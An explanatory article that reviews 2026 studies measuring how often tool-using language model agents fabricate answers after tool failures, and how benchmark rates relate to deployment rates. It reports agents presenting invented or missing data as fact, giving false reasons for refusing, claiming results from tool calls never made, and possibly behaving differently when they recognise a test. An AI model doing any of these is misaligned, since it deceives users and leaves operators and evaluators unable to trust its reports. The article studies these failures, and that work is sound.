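# Estimating Real-World Error Rates of Language Model Tools from Fabrication Benchmarks

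## Why a benchmark rate is not a deployment rate

A language model agent is a language model that can query outside software, such as a database, a search engine or a company's internal records, while it composes an answer. That software sometimes fails. In a fabrication benchmark, researchers make the software return nothing usable and count how often the agent asserts an answer anyway. The benchmark rate therefore measures how often the agent fabricates an answer after a failure. The rate at which users of a working product receive fabricated answers also depends on how often the software fails, and in what way.

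*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a bank account. A user asks an agent for the balance of account ACCT-88213-K, and the agent queries the account service. The service returns the status "ok", but with the string `#Zx!!` where the balance should be. The agent tells the user that the current balance is $4,182.30. Nothing in the service's reply supports that figure, but neither the user nor the bank can tell it from a correct balance unless someone compares the agent's answer with what the service returned.

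### The terms

The agent's request to the account service is a *tool call*, and the service's response is the *payload*. The *harness* is the software between the model and its tools. It supplies the model's prompt (its standing instructions), runs its tool calls and returns the payloads. The model receives only what the harness passes on, so the harness is a convenient place to simulate a tool failure. Singh (2026) did this in *Guardrails as Scapegoats* by replacing each tool's payload with a defective one before the original reached the agent.

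A *signalled failure* is a failed call whose response indicates the failure, such as a timeout or a server error. A *silent failure* is a failed call whose response indicates success, typically with HTTP status 200 (the code for a successful request), but contains no usable or correct data. The unreadable balance and an empty list where records should be are both silent failures. Such failures also occur outside laboratories. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) queried a commercial people-search service for staff at companies of a certain size. It returned 28,417 records for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", both with status 200 and no error. An agent that receives the empty result cannot tell whether no such people exist or the service did not recognize the term.

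*Fabrication* is asserting as fact a value or result that the tool outputs do not support, such as an invented figure of $4,182.30. Singh's definition also covers stating a balance of $0, or reporting "no transactions found" as a verified result, when the payload was merely empty. An *unfaithful refusal* is declining to answer and giving a false reason, such as a privacy rule that does not exist. It does a different kind of damage because, as Singh points out, the operator sees what looks like a proper refusal and does not notice the broken call.

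A *grader*, usually another language model, sorts the responses into these classes. It has to see the payload, because "$4,182.30" looks ordinary on its own. Sethi and colleagues gave their grader the question, the payload, the response and a description of what the tool can do. Without the description, the grader could not have checked whether an agent's stated reason for refusing was true.

### Conditional rate and overall rate

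Suppose a test yields 14 fabrications in 100 forced failures, close to the rate that Sethi and colleagues measured for one model under one prompt. This 14% is a *conditional fabrication rate*, the share of failed calls after which the agent fabricates. A product's operator wants to know the overall rate, the share of all calls that end in fabrication.

The operator can't estimate how many fabrications to expect in 100 ordinary calls without knowing how many of those calls fail, because the test's 14% fabrication rate applies only to failed calls. If 50 fail, the expected number is about 7. If 2 fail, it is 0.28, so most batches of 100 calls will contain no fabrication of this kind. If none fail, there will be no fabrications of this kind.

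In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(failure and fabrication) = P(failure) × P(fabrication | failure)

The benchmark supplies the last term. The term before it, the *failure frequency*, depends on the deployment's databases, vendors and network, and on how well the agent words its queries. The table applies the same 14% to three deployments with invented failure counts.

| Failed calls in 10,000 | Fabrications after a failure | Share of all calls |
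|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 0.07% |
| 500 | 70 | 0.7% |
| 2,000 | 280 | 2.8% |

The agent and its benchmark score are the same in every row, and the overall rate still varies by a factor of 40.

Even this multiplication assumes that failures in use resemble the failures in the test. Sethi and colleagues spread their items evenly over eight kinds of failure, two signalled and six silent, and fabrication almost never followed the signalled kinds. If a deployment's failures were mostly signalled ones such as timeouts, the same agent would have a conditional rate far below 14%. The 14% therefore depends on the *failure mix*, the proportions in which the kinds of failure occur.

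The table also leaves out the calls that succeeded. An agent can misreport good data, and the *clean-call fabrication rate* is the share of successful calls after which it does so. When failures are rare, this rate can matter more than the one the benchmark measures. In the first row, 9,950 calls return good data. If the agent misreports the data from one in a thousand of them (again an invented figure), it produces about 10 fabrications, compared with 7 from the failed calls.

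### Three differences between test and use

The most obvious difference is that benchmark testers force the failure. In the benchmark by Sethi and colleagues, the agent has to call the tool, every payload is unusable, and each retry returns the same payload. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, came closer to ordinary work. They injected faults such as timeouts, locked databases and truncated results into multi-step tasks on a real file system, and most of the faults left the agent another way to reach the answer. But they still ran each model 525 times with faults and 90 times without, so 85% of runs contained a failure. The researchers chose that rate, as well as the 50% chance that a retry would succeed after a timeout, so neither figure is evidence about any product.

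The researchers do not present their benchmark rates as deployment rates. Sethi and colleagues note that their tools are stubs with fixed outputs, so the results are evidence about how a model treats a failed response, not about the distribution of real failures. Li and colleagues criticize robustness testing more widely because testers inject a distribution of faults that they have not measured.

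Testers also select hard cases. Every question in the bank-account benchmark asks for an exact value from a fictional record, which only the tool can supply. Real users ask such questions too, but they also ask many that give the agent less opportunity for error. The effect that selection can have is easier to see outside tool use, where OpenAI has published both a benchmark rate and an estimated deployment rate. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.822 for avoiding prohibited harassment, a failure rate of 17.8%, on conversations built around cases that earlier models had handled poorly. For a sample broadly representative of recent traffic, OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of conversation turns would break the harassment policy, which makes the hard-case figure about 300 times larger.

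That ratio indicates how wrong a reader can be when they mistake a hard-case rate for an everyday one. It is not reliable for converting one rate into the other, because the two measurements differ in more than the choice of conversations, and OpenAI describes the method behind the smaller figure as experimental. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its challenging prompts "are not representative of average production traffic".

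Finally, the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, list this as one reason why test results may poorly reflect behaviour in deployment, and found that a model could label nearly all transcripts from conventional tests as tests. A fictional account number and a balance of `#Zx!!` may well be clues that the model is being tested.

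Forcing failures and choosing hard cases will generally raise a test rate above the everyday one. But a model that infers it is being tested might report failures more scrupulously than it does in deployment, which would make the conditional rate itself too low. For this reason, and because of the clean calls, a benchmark rate is not a safe upper limit on what users will encounter.

### What forcing a failure is good for

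Researchers still have good reason to force failures. Suppose that one call in 1,000 fails silently (an invented figure) and that the agent fabricates after 14% of those failures. An investigator who wanted 140 fabrications to study would need about a million ordinary calls, but only about 1,000 calls with staged failures.

Planting defects makes answers easier to check, which matters as much as reducing the number of calls. In live traffic, nobody may know the right answer, but a tester who planted the defective payload knows what the agent received. Kaynar and colleagues built their tasks with machine-checkable answers for this reason. In one task, a truncated read returned half of a table, and the agent added up those rows and reported total revenue of $32,000. The sum was correct for the rows the agent saw, so only someone who knew that the full table came to $48,750 could mark it wrong.

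Forcing failures also allows fair comparisons. Sethi and colleagues asked the same model the same 688 questions with and without an added instruction to declare whether retrieval had worked, so they could attribute the change in its answers to the instruction. In live traffic, the questions, failures and users would also have varied.

Stress tests are also better suited to very rare and severe errors. Williams and colleagues, who sample ordinary conversations, concede that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of 1 million. They suggest that future versions could deliberately over-sample situations where trouble is likely and then correct for the bias. A forced-failure benchmark is the extreme case of this over-sampling, but its readers still have to correct for the bias themselves.

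### The quantity to estimate, and who needs it

The quantity to estimate is *exposure*, the share of calls, turns or tasks in real use that end with a fabricated result reaching the user. For the bank, this is the share of the agent's answers in an ordinary week that give customers account information the account service did not supply. Estimating it requires the frequency of each kind of failure, the rate of fabrication after each kind and after clean calls, and the share of fabrications that a later check stops before the customer reads them. The estimate must also state its unit. A task that involves 20 calls has 20 chances for a fabrication, so exposure per task can be much higher than exposure per call.

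Li and colleagues use "exposure" differently. They count an agent as exposed when it runs into a silent failure, whatever it then tells the user, and they rightly add that an agent that receives zero rows and cautiously reports this has done nothing wrong. Exposure in the sense of fabricated results reaching users excludes that agent, but it still does not measure harm, since some customers may check a wrong balance before acting on it.

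An operator deciding whether to release an agent needs this number because the benchmark rate alone could justify either releasing it or delaying it. Consider an agent that makes 100,000 calls a day and fabricates after 14% of silent failures. If one call in 20,000 fails silently, the agent fabricates less than once a day on average. If one call in 100 does, it fabricates about 140 times a day. (Both failure frequencies are invented.) In the second case the operator would have good reason to delay the release, and might do better to repair the tools than to look for another model. Sethi and colleagues propose, for example, converting silent failures into signalled ones before the payload reaches the model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that work on estimating everyday error rates has informed the company's mitigations and deployment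 decisions.

An outside auditor is in a weaker position because they can run a fabrication benchmark but often can't see the logs that would show how frequently tools fail. OpenAI acknowledges that developers have better access to representative conversations than external auditors do. The auditor can ask the developer for counts of failed calls by type, with a sample of payloads, which would narrow the estimate more than running the benchmark again.

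Benchmark scores leave out how often tools fail silently, and that rate can reverse a buyer's ranking of two agents. Suppose one vendor's agent fabricates after 10% of silent failures and a rival's after 20%, but the first vendor's tools fail silently on 2% of calls and the rival's on 0.2%. In every 10,000 calls, the agent with the better benchmark score would produce 20 fabrications after silent failures, and the rival would produce 4. Before relying on the scores, the buyer should ask both vendors how often their tools return a success code without a usable result, and how they know.

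## What fabrication benchmarks count, and out of what

A published fabrication rate is the number of times some event occurred divided by the number of cases in which the researchers looked for it. Before using the rate in an estimate, a reader needs to know which event the researchers counted, what they divided by, and which cases they dropped beforehand. Three studies published between July and November 2026 made tools fail on purpose and found rates of 56.6%, 13.95% and 17.3%. The studies tested different models, but they also counted different events and chose their runs differently.

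### What counts as a fabrication

Singh gave four agents 30 routine office requests, such as looking up the balance of a numbered account. Each request required one of 12 stub tools (small programs standing in for real services), which covered customer records, personnel files, finance, contracts and medical records. Every tool returned status 200 with one of four defective payloads: an empty list, a null value, an unfamiliar error code where the data should be, or a record containing only an ID. Singh tested every combination of agent, request and payload, for a total of 480 runs. Of the 396 runs that produced a valid response, 56.6% ended in fabrication.

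In most of these fabrications, according to Singh, the agent presented an empty or malformed payload as a genuine "no data" result rather than inventing a figure. One response that counted as a fabrication told the user that there seemed to be no profile data for user usr_4821. A response that counted as honest told the user that the agent had been unable to retrieve the profile of usr_1193, and that the data might not be available. Only the first presents the absence of data as a fact about the record. The distinction matters because a nurse who reads that a patient has no recorded allergies may act on it. But 56.6% is not the rate of invented balances, and whether a "no data" answer is false depends on whether the record exists.

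Sethi and colleagues wrote 1,024 questions about 16 fictional internal systems and paired each with one of eight kinds of failure. They sorted the answers into honest reports of the failure, unfaithful refusals, hedged responses (a value with a warning) and fabrications (a value without one). Under their "deployment" prompt, which told the model to base its answer on what the tool returned, 13.95% of the 688 responses they analysed were fabrications. Adding the one unfaithful refusal gives what they call the dishonest rate, 14.10%. Across all their experiments, only one of 5,111 responses was hedged.

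The fabrication label applies both when an agent invents a balance of $4,182.30 and when it passes on an unusable string as the balance, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!" A customer could believe the first answer but would notice that something was wrong with the second. The published rates combine the two, so the share of answers that could deceive a customer is probably below 13.95%, by an unknown amount.

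Kaynar and colleagues ran four models through 30 tasks, each requiring a minimum of two to seven tool calls, and injected one of nine kinds of fault at a planned point. A grader then compared the final answer with the known correct one. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, 45.6% ended in a correct answer, 37.1% in an honest failure (the agent reported that the data were unavailable, or stated no result) and 17.3% in a fabrication. Fabrication here means any answer that asserts wrong or unsupported values.

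This definition is in one respect wider than Sethi and colleagues', because it includes ordinary mistakes. An agent that recovers from a timeout and then adds up a column incorrectly counts as fabricating. But comparing answers with the truth also catches errors that a grader with only the payload would miss, such as the $32,000 total from half a table.

The share of runs in which a model fabricated ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, with Llama-3.1-70B at 18.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 19.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% of runs, compared with 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often, so a model's success rate is a poor predictor of its fabrication rate.

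### What the researchers divided by

Singh discarded 84 of the 480 runs before calculating the main rate. In 66 of them the agent kept calling tools until it reached the step limit, and the other 18 ended in errors when the harness checked the agent's tool call. The defective payload with the unfamiliar error code accounted for 37 of the 84, because the Llama models tended to retry endlessly when they received it. The discarded runs were therefore spread very unevenly across models, and which model looks worst depends on whether the denominator includes them. The fabrication counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages, and the last column includes the discarded runs.

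| Model | Valid responses out of 120 | Fabrications | Share of valid responses | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 47 | 74.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 120 | 66 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 117 | 63 | 53.8% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96 | 48 | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| All four | 396 | 224 | 56.6% | 46.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B has the highest rate by one measure and the lowest by the other. Singh takes the 74.6% as a sign that smaller models are more prone to fabricate, which is true of the answers it gave. The last column is more useful for estimating exposure, because a run that never finishes delivers no false answer. If a product's harness cut off the retries and required an answer, those runs could produce false answers too. If all 84 discarded runs had ended in fabrication, the overall rate would have been 64.2%.

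Sethi and colleagues did the opposite. They kept episodes that produced no text in the denominator, which can only lower the rate, and dropped some questions instead. They removed 336 of the 1,024 items because the question asked for something outside the tool's declared purpose, so an agent that declined on those grounds was telling the truth. Their main results use the remaining 688 items. The 14% therefore applies to questions that a working tool could have answered. An operator whose users often ask for data that no tool holds can't assume the same rate for those questions.

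Kaynar and colleagues counted every run, including 118 in which the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. Leaving those runs out would raise the pooled fabrication rate from 17.3% to 18.3% at most. Counting every run matters much more for truncated results, which they call "partial success" and which had the highest fabrication rate of any fault, 38.3%. They made 324 such runs for each version of the agent. The fault occurred in 307, but in 84 of these it changed nothing, for instance because the result had only one row. That leaves 223 runs in which the agent received truncated data. If all of the roughly 124 fabrications came from those runs, the rate when truncation removed something would be about 56%, so the true rate probably lies between 38% and 56%.

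Multi-step tasks also differ from single lookups because the agent can succeed. In the lookups, no correct answer was available, so every response was either an honest failure or some kind of misreport. In the longer tasks, an agent could often reach the answer by another route, and each success lowers the fabrication rate without showing how honest the agent is when it is stuck. Excluding the correct runs gives a closer comparison with the lookups. Fabrications made up 32% of the remaining runs. By this measure Claude Haiku 4.5 is the worst of the four models at 51%, compared with 32% for Llama-3.1-8B, 28% for Llama-3.1-70B and 17% for DeepSeek-V4. Llama-3.1-8B fabricated more often overall mainly because it failed more often.

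### Rates by type of failure

Headline rates also average over types of failure that affect agents very differently. The next table gives the dishonest rates that Sethi and colleagues measured for gemini-2.5-flash under the deployment prompt, with 86 questions for each type of failure. The counts are again calculated from the percentages.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses out of 86 | Rate |
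|---|---|---|
| Status "ok", value replaced by a redaction mark | 39 | 45.3% |
| Status "ok", value corrupted | 20 | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", value out of date or unavailable | 16 | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", needed field missing | 12 | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", no data | 7 | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", response cut off before the value | 3 | 3.5% |
| Status "error", server error | 0 | 0.0% |
| Status "error", timeout | 0 | 0.0% |

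All 97 dishonest responses followed silent failures, and 39 of them followed a single type. Excluding the two types of failure that were signalled raises the overall rate from 14.10% to 18.8% (97 out of 516), which is a better starting point for an operator who counts silent failures separately. Both rates are imprecise because questions about the same system resemble one another. The 95% interval around 14.10% runs from 8.05% to 20.75%.

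They explain the ranking by arguing that agents go wrong most often when something else fills the field where the answer should be, such as a redaction mark or a corrupted string. In a response that stops early, by contrast, the field is visibly missing.

Kaynar and colleagues found a similarly large spread in their longer tasks, pooled over four models:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
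|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated or degraded result | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program exited with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

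Truncation is the least dangerous silent failure in the first table and the most dangerous fault in the second, but the two studies use similar words for different payloads. In the lookups, truncation removed the requested value, so the agent had nothing to report. In the longer tasks, it removed some of the rows and left the rest looking like a complete table. Singh's truncated payload is a record with only an ID. An operator who wants to use a rate from one of these tables has to match the payload, not just the name of the fault.

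Empty results show a similar discrepancy. Sethi and colleagues found 8.1% dishonesty when the tool returned no data, whereas in Singh's study fabrication was the most common outcome for every payload. Both definitions cover reading missing data as "none", so the written definitions don't explain the gap. The difference may come from the questions. An agent asked for an exact balance has to withhold a number if it finds nothing, which looks like an honest report. An agent asked to pull up a profile can reply that there is no profile, which Singh's grader treated as a fabrication. The models and prompts also differed, and neither study separates these causes.

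### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of a faulty payload affects fabrication by varying only that content. On 27 tasks, the same call went wrong at the same point, but the agent received a misleading partial result, a valid but empty result, or an explicit notice that the data were unavailable. The agent fabricated in 35.2% of runs after the partial result, about 20% after the empty result, and 16.0% after the notice. This is stronger evidence than the table of faults, because each fault in the table also affected a different selection of tasks.

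The mechanism is called *silent ingestion*. The agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first receives them, without retrying the call or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on them. In 609 runs, the agent was due to receive truncated or malformed data with no error message. It repeated the call at most once in 554 of these runs, and 27.8% of those 554 ended in fabrication.

Kaynar and colleagues reject a rival explanation, that agents fabricate under pressure after repeated retries have used up their steps. Among faults that retrying can't fix, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried at most once. But this gap seems to come mostly from the kind of fault. A truncated table never visibly fails, so runs with truncated data fall into the low-retry group and raise its rate. When the system denied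 access, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. Persistent retrying did not raise fabrication, which is evidence against the pressure explanation, but the comparison is not evidence that retrying reduces fabrication.

Another of their results supports silent ingestion more directly. When they stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning before acting, the share of correct answers hardly changed, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. One would expect this if writing out its reasoning sometimes lets an agent notice that a result looks incomplete.

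### Do agents fabricate after an error message?

The studies' results differ for signalled failures. Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest responses in 172 signalled failures under the deployment prompt, and at most 1.2% for either type under the other prompts in their breakdown. In Kaynar and colleagues' longer tasks, between 6.1% and 15.3% of runs ended in fabrication after signalled faults. Chance doesn't explain the difference, because if the 172 responses were independent, a true rate above about 1.7% would be unlikely to produce no dishonest responses.

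The wider definition probably accounts for part of the gap. After a timeout, each retry had a 50% chance of success, so many agents went on to receive good data and then had several more steps in which to make an unrelated mistake. Kaynar and colleagues do not subtract from their reported rates the wrong answers that the same models give in runs without faults, so it is unclear how many of the fabrications after a timeout are related to the timeout.

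Longer tasks also give an agent more material for constructing an answer. An agent that requests a single account balance and gets an error has no data to use, but one that needs two files and can open only one might total the figures in that file and present the sum as complete.

The choice of models seems to matter as much. In the experiment with controlled payloads, Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 33% of runs after an explicit notice that the data were unavailable, while DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in none. DeepSeek-V4's result matches the 0% that Sethi and colleagues found for gemini-2.5-flash, even though the tasks had several steps. A model can therefore complete a long task without fabricating after an explicit error, and part of the 6% to 15% comes from pooling a weak model with stronger ones. Running the same model through both benchmarks would show how much remains without pooling. Until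 then, an operator with a multi-step agent should not assume that the fabrication rate after signalled failures is zero.

### Misreporting good data

The clean-call fabrication rate requires a different kind of test, in which the tool works. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors that remain after a correct call into four classes. The answer may contradict the data, add content that the data do not support, omit something the user asked for, or refer to an action that no available tool can perform, such as booking a table. A rate that merged all four would overstate fabrication, because an omission asserts nothing and added background knowledge may be true. Ivanov and colleagues built their dataset to train and test detectors, and they created many of its errors by editing correct examples, so the proportion of faulty examples does not show how often models make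 such errors.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured the error rates of 19 models on 750 questions that required a tool. The questions came from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The tools worked, but each returned a value that contradicted what a model had probably memorised. In one illustration, the tool gives a share price of $247.83 where the training data would suggest about $180. An answer failed in one of three ways. In a *tool-skip*, the model never made a valid call. In a *result-ignore*, the model made the call, but its answer did not reflect the returned data. In an *output-fabrication*, the model added details, such as dates or percentages, that the tool had not returned.

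All three rates use the full 750 questions as the denominator, including those on which the model never called the tool. Grok-4.3, the best model overall, ignored the result on 1.74% of questions, fabricated output on 0.13%, and skipped the call on 11.80%. A clean-call rate should count only the questions on which the model made the call, which raises Grok-4.3's combined rate of ignored results and fabricated output from 1.87% to about 2.1%. The same conversion gives about 1.0% for Qwen3.6-27B, 6.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.8% for GPT-5.4-Mini and 8.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All the models fall between 1.0% and 8.7%, except two Llama-3.1 models at 17% and 40%.

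These rates probably overstate the error rate in ordinary use, because most payloads don't contradict anything the model has memorised, and a result-ignore can be an empty or generic answer that misleads nobody. But Soni's prompts were unusually emphatic that the model must use the tool's value over its memory, so a product with a weaker prompt might do worse. The rate also varies by subject: among the 17 models other than the Llamas, Soni found a median of 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity, using a simple rule to detect ignored results.

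*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) provides a rough check without such traps. The study used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools, and a program recomputed the correct result for each task. On clean runs, DeepSeek-V3 made the right calls with the right parameters in 73.9% of cases but completed the task correctly in only 69.3%, so about 6% of its runs with the right calls still went wrong. The figure was about 9% for GPT-4.1-mini and 24% for GPT-4o-mini. These percentages are upper limits on misreporting because they also include omitted values and errors in the records the agent was supposed to create.

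Even a rate of 1% would be important. In the earlier example of 10,000 calls, it would add about 100 fabrications to the 7 that followed the 50 failed calls. But the 1% comes from a test designed to provoke errors, so the everyday rate may be lower.

Long tables raise the rate further. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang took flight lists that real booking services had returned to an AI travel agent and asked the agent only to present them. The study ran 50 queries in each of four formats, for 200 trials. In the three formats where the model wrote out the list, 11% to 13% of the table's cells were wrong, with errors such as altered times, abbreviated names and missing rows. In the fourth, the software sent the data straight to the screen, so the model could not change them. These rates cover only the presentation step, not the whole service.

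In a follow-up, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, Hoang (2026) scored 339 turns of conversation in which gemini-2.5-flash had to write out the table again after each request. On average 82.7% of the fields were right, but only 45.7% of the turns were fully correct, so the error rate is about 17% if we count fields and 54% if we count turns. Hoang counts a turn as wrong if a single field differs or the number of rows is off, reasoning that if a flight is missing, the user never learns about that booking. A missing row is a serious omission but not a fabrication in the sense used here, so neither figure can be used directly as a clean-call fabrication rate.

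The follow-up also varied the length of the list while keeping its opening rows identical. The share of fully correct answers fell from 83% with 5 rows to 6% with 100. A deployment that returns single values would therefore need a different clean-call rate from one that returns long lists, even with the same model. Hoang works for AwardWise, which runs the travel agent. The company's product sends the rows directly to the screen, and 92.3% of turns in that design were fully correct. The 45.7% applies to an alternative design that the company's customers do not use.

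### Reporting a call that never happened

Gurram counted runs in which an agent obtained no tool output but still asserted a result that only a tool could have supplied. Across 13 models, the rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are lower bounds because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge model identified.

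The figures come from an experiment in which Gurram tampered with the first tool call. The tampering makes little difference here, because an agent that makes no call leaves nothing to tamper with. Rates were similar in a separate count on clean runs of seven of the models, which used a slightly different definition. They ranged from 0% for GPT-4.1-nano to 51.0% for Gemini-2.0-Flash. Simulated tools don't seem to be responsible either. In a pilot in which four OpenAI models attempted 80 tasks each, the models fabricated without a successful call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. Gurram traces most of the problem to the harness, which let a model write a request and a final answer together and then stopped before running the request.

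The denominator is again easy to misread. DeepSeek-V3 called a tool in 172 of its 200 runs, and the judge found a fabricated result in 24 of the other 28. Its fabrication rate is 12% of all runs but 86% of the runs without a call. GPT-4o-mini made no call in 120 runs but fabricated a result in only 29 of them.

Soni's tool-skip rate can't substitute for this quantity because it includes refusals and other answers that may have been honest. Two models that Soni left out of the main ranking, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, show the dishonest kind clearly. Neither made a clean tool call, yet some of their answers cited a tool by name and then gave plausible values. The software that reads tool calls may have been partly responsible for mistral-7b's lack of clean calls.

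A calculation that starts from the number of failed calls, or even from the number of all calls, leaves out fabrications in which the model reports a result without making a call. These need a separate term, counted per task, which an operator can measure by checking the harness's logs for such answers.

### Calls, runs and responses

None of the headline rates is strictly a rate per tool call.

| Study | Event | Counted out of | Rate | Models tested |
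|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | Invented value, or missing data presented as a finding | Valid responses after a silent failure | 56.6% | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and 3.3 |
| Sethi and colleagues | Value given without a warning | Responses after a failed lookup | 13.95% | gemini-2.5-flash |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Wrong or unsupported final answer | Multi-step runs with a planned fault | 17.3% | Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
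| Soni | Result ignored or output fabricated | Questions that required a tool | 0.8–32.0% | 19 models, from Llama 3.1 to Grok-4.3 |
| Hoang, first study | Wrong cell | Cells in a presented table | 11–13% | One travel agent |
| Hoang, follow-up | Any error in the table | Turns of conversation | 54.3% | gemini-2.5-flash |
| Gurram | Tool result reported without a call | Runs | 0–42.5% | 13 models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to Gemini-2.5-Flash |

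The rate for single lookups is the closest to a rate per failed call, because each run contains one question and one broken tool. But the agents that Sethi and colleagues tested could retry, so one response may follow several failed calls. An operator who multiplied this rate, 13.95%, by all the failed calls in a log, including retries, would count some fabrications more than once. The rate for multi-step runs is further from a rate per call, because the agents took 11 steps on average and the fault was planned for only one point in the task.

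Many of the tested models are old. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo and the Llama 3 models date from 2024 or earlier, and gemini-2.5-flash from 2025. Soni tested the most recent set, but its models are mostly small or mid-sized. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest current models, appears only as the grader in Kaynar and colleagues' study.

The studies give only weak support for assuming that newer models fabricate less and adjusting the figures downwards. DeepSeek-V4 did much better than the Llama models on faulty tools, but Claude Haiku 4.5, also newer, fabricated about as often as Llama-3.1-70B. On Soni's questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash misreported good data at more than twice the rate of the older Qwen2.5-72B. An operator who needs a rate for a current model will have to run the test on that model.

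## Whether a test rate can be scaled by a fixed factor

Running a benchmark is easier than auditing live traffic, so an operator may want to estimate the everyday rate by dividing the benchmark rate by a constant. In OpenAI's harassment figures for GPT-5.5, the hard-case rate was about 300 times the everyday rate. If that ratio held for other models and other errors, an operator could divide any hard-case rate by 300 and skip the audit.

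OpenAI has scaled a test result by a fixed factor in its own safety reports. To test for gender stereotypes, it sends a model the same requests under male and female names and compares the responses. The test has more than 600 prompts, all of which drew biased responses from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, at a high rate. In its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on GPT-5.2, OpenAI divides the result by 10 because it considers the prompts ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) keeps the division but no longer predicts that models will be "about ten times less biased" in typical use. Neither report compares the estimate with a measured rate of bias in live traffic. Even if 10 was the right factor for GPT-4o-mini, it may be wrong for a newer model, which may respond well to those prompts and badly to others.

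### One model, nine ratios

To check the shortcut, we need a test rate and a production rate for the same model. Williams and colleagues published both for nine kinds of content that OpenAI's policies prohibit. The test rates come from the "Challenging Prompts", real ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI selected because earlier models had responded badly. The production rates come from about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The last column shows the ratio of the two rates.

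| Prohibited content | Failures on the test | Failures per 100,000 turns in use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 351 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 276 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 182 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | none |
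| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | none |

The harassment ratio, 331, is close to the one for GPT-5.5. But an operator who applied it to the other categories would have expected 51 violent responses per 100,000 turns, nearly four times the real number, and 20 with prohibited sexual content, less than a fifth of the real number. The largest of the seven ratios is 20 times the smallest. Chance can't explain much of that spread, since even the lowest production rate, 3.7 per 100,000, amounts to about 26 failures in 700,000 turns.

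The shortcut works even less well for the last two rows, because zero divided by any constant is still zero. GPT-5.4 passed every extremism prompt and every prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, yet it produced both kinds of content in use. At its production rates, a service that handles a million turns a day (an invented figure) would produce 46 extremist responses and 114 responses that help with non-violent wrongdoing every day. The three models before GPT-5.4 also had a 0% failure rate on the extremism prompts, while the production rate went from 0.1 to 2.0 to 0.8 per 100,000 turns. Models can fail these prompts, as GPT-5.5 did on 7.5% of them, according to OpenAI.

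Using a separate constant for each category is not much better. The harassment ratio was 753 for GPT-5, 418 for GPT-5.1 and 339 for GPT-5.2. The hate ratio fell from 1,026 for GPT-5 to 118 for GPT-5.2. Only the violence ratio was fairly steady, ranging from about 800 to 1,280. If an operator had applied each category's GPT-5.2 ratio to GPT-5.4's test rate, the estimate for harassment would have been almost exact, at 62 per 100,000, but three of the other six estimates would have been wrong by more than a factor of two. In five of the seven categories, the operator would have come closer by ignoring the test and assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 had.

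Grading errors make the ratios even less stable. GPT-5.5 failed 13.2% of the hate prompts, but OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate prohibited text, and its policies allow such translations. Dividing 13.2% by a constant would have carried the error into the production estimate.

The names of these tests can also mislead readers into taking the failure rates for production rates, when only the conversations come from production. OpenAI's system cards call the set "Production Benchmarks", and its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra refers to "challenging requests drawn from production".

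### Fitting a curve

Williams and colleagues also tried a more flexible conversion. For each category they fitted the equation

log(production rate) = α × log(test rate) + β

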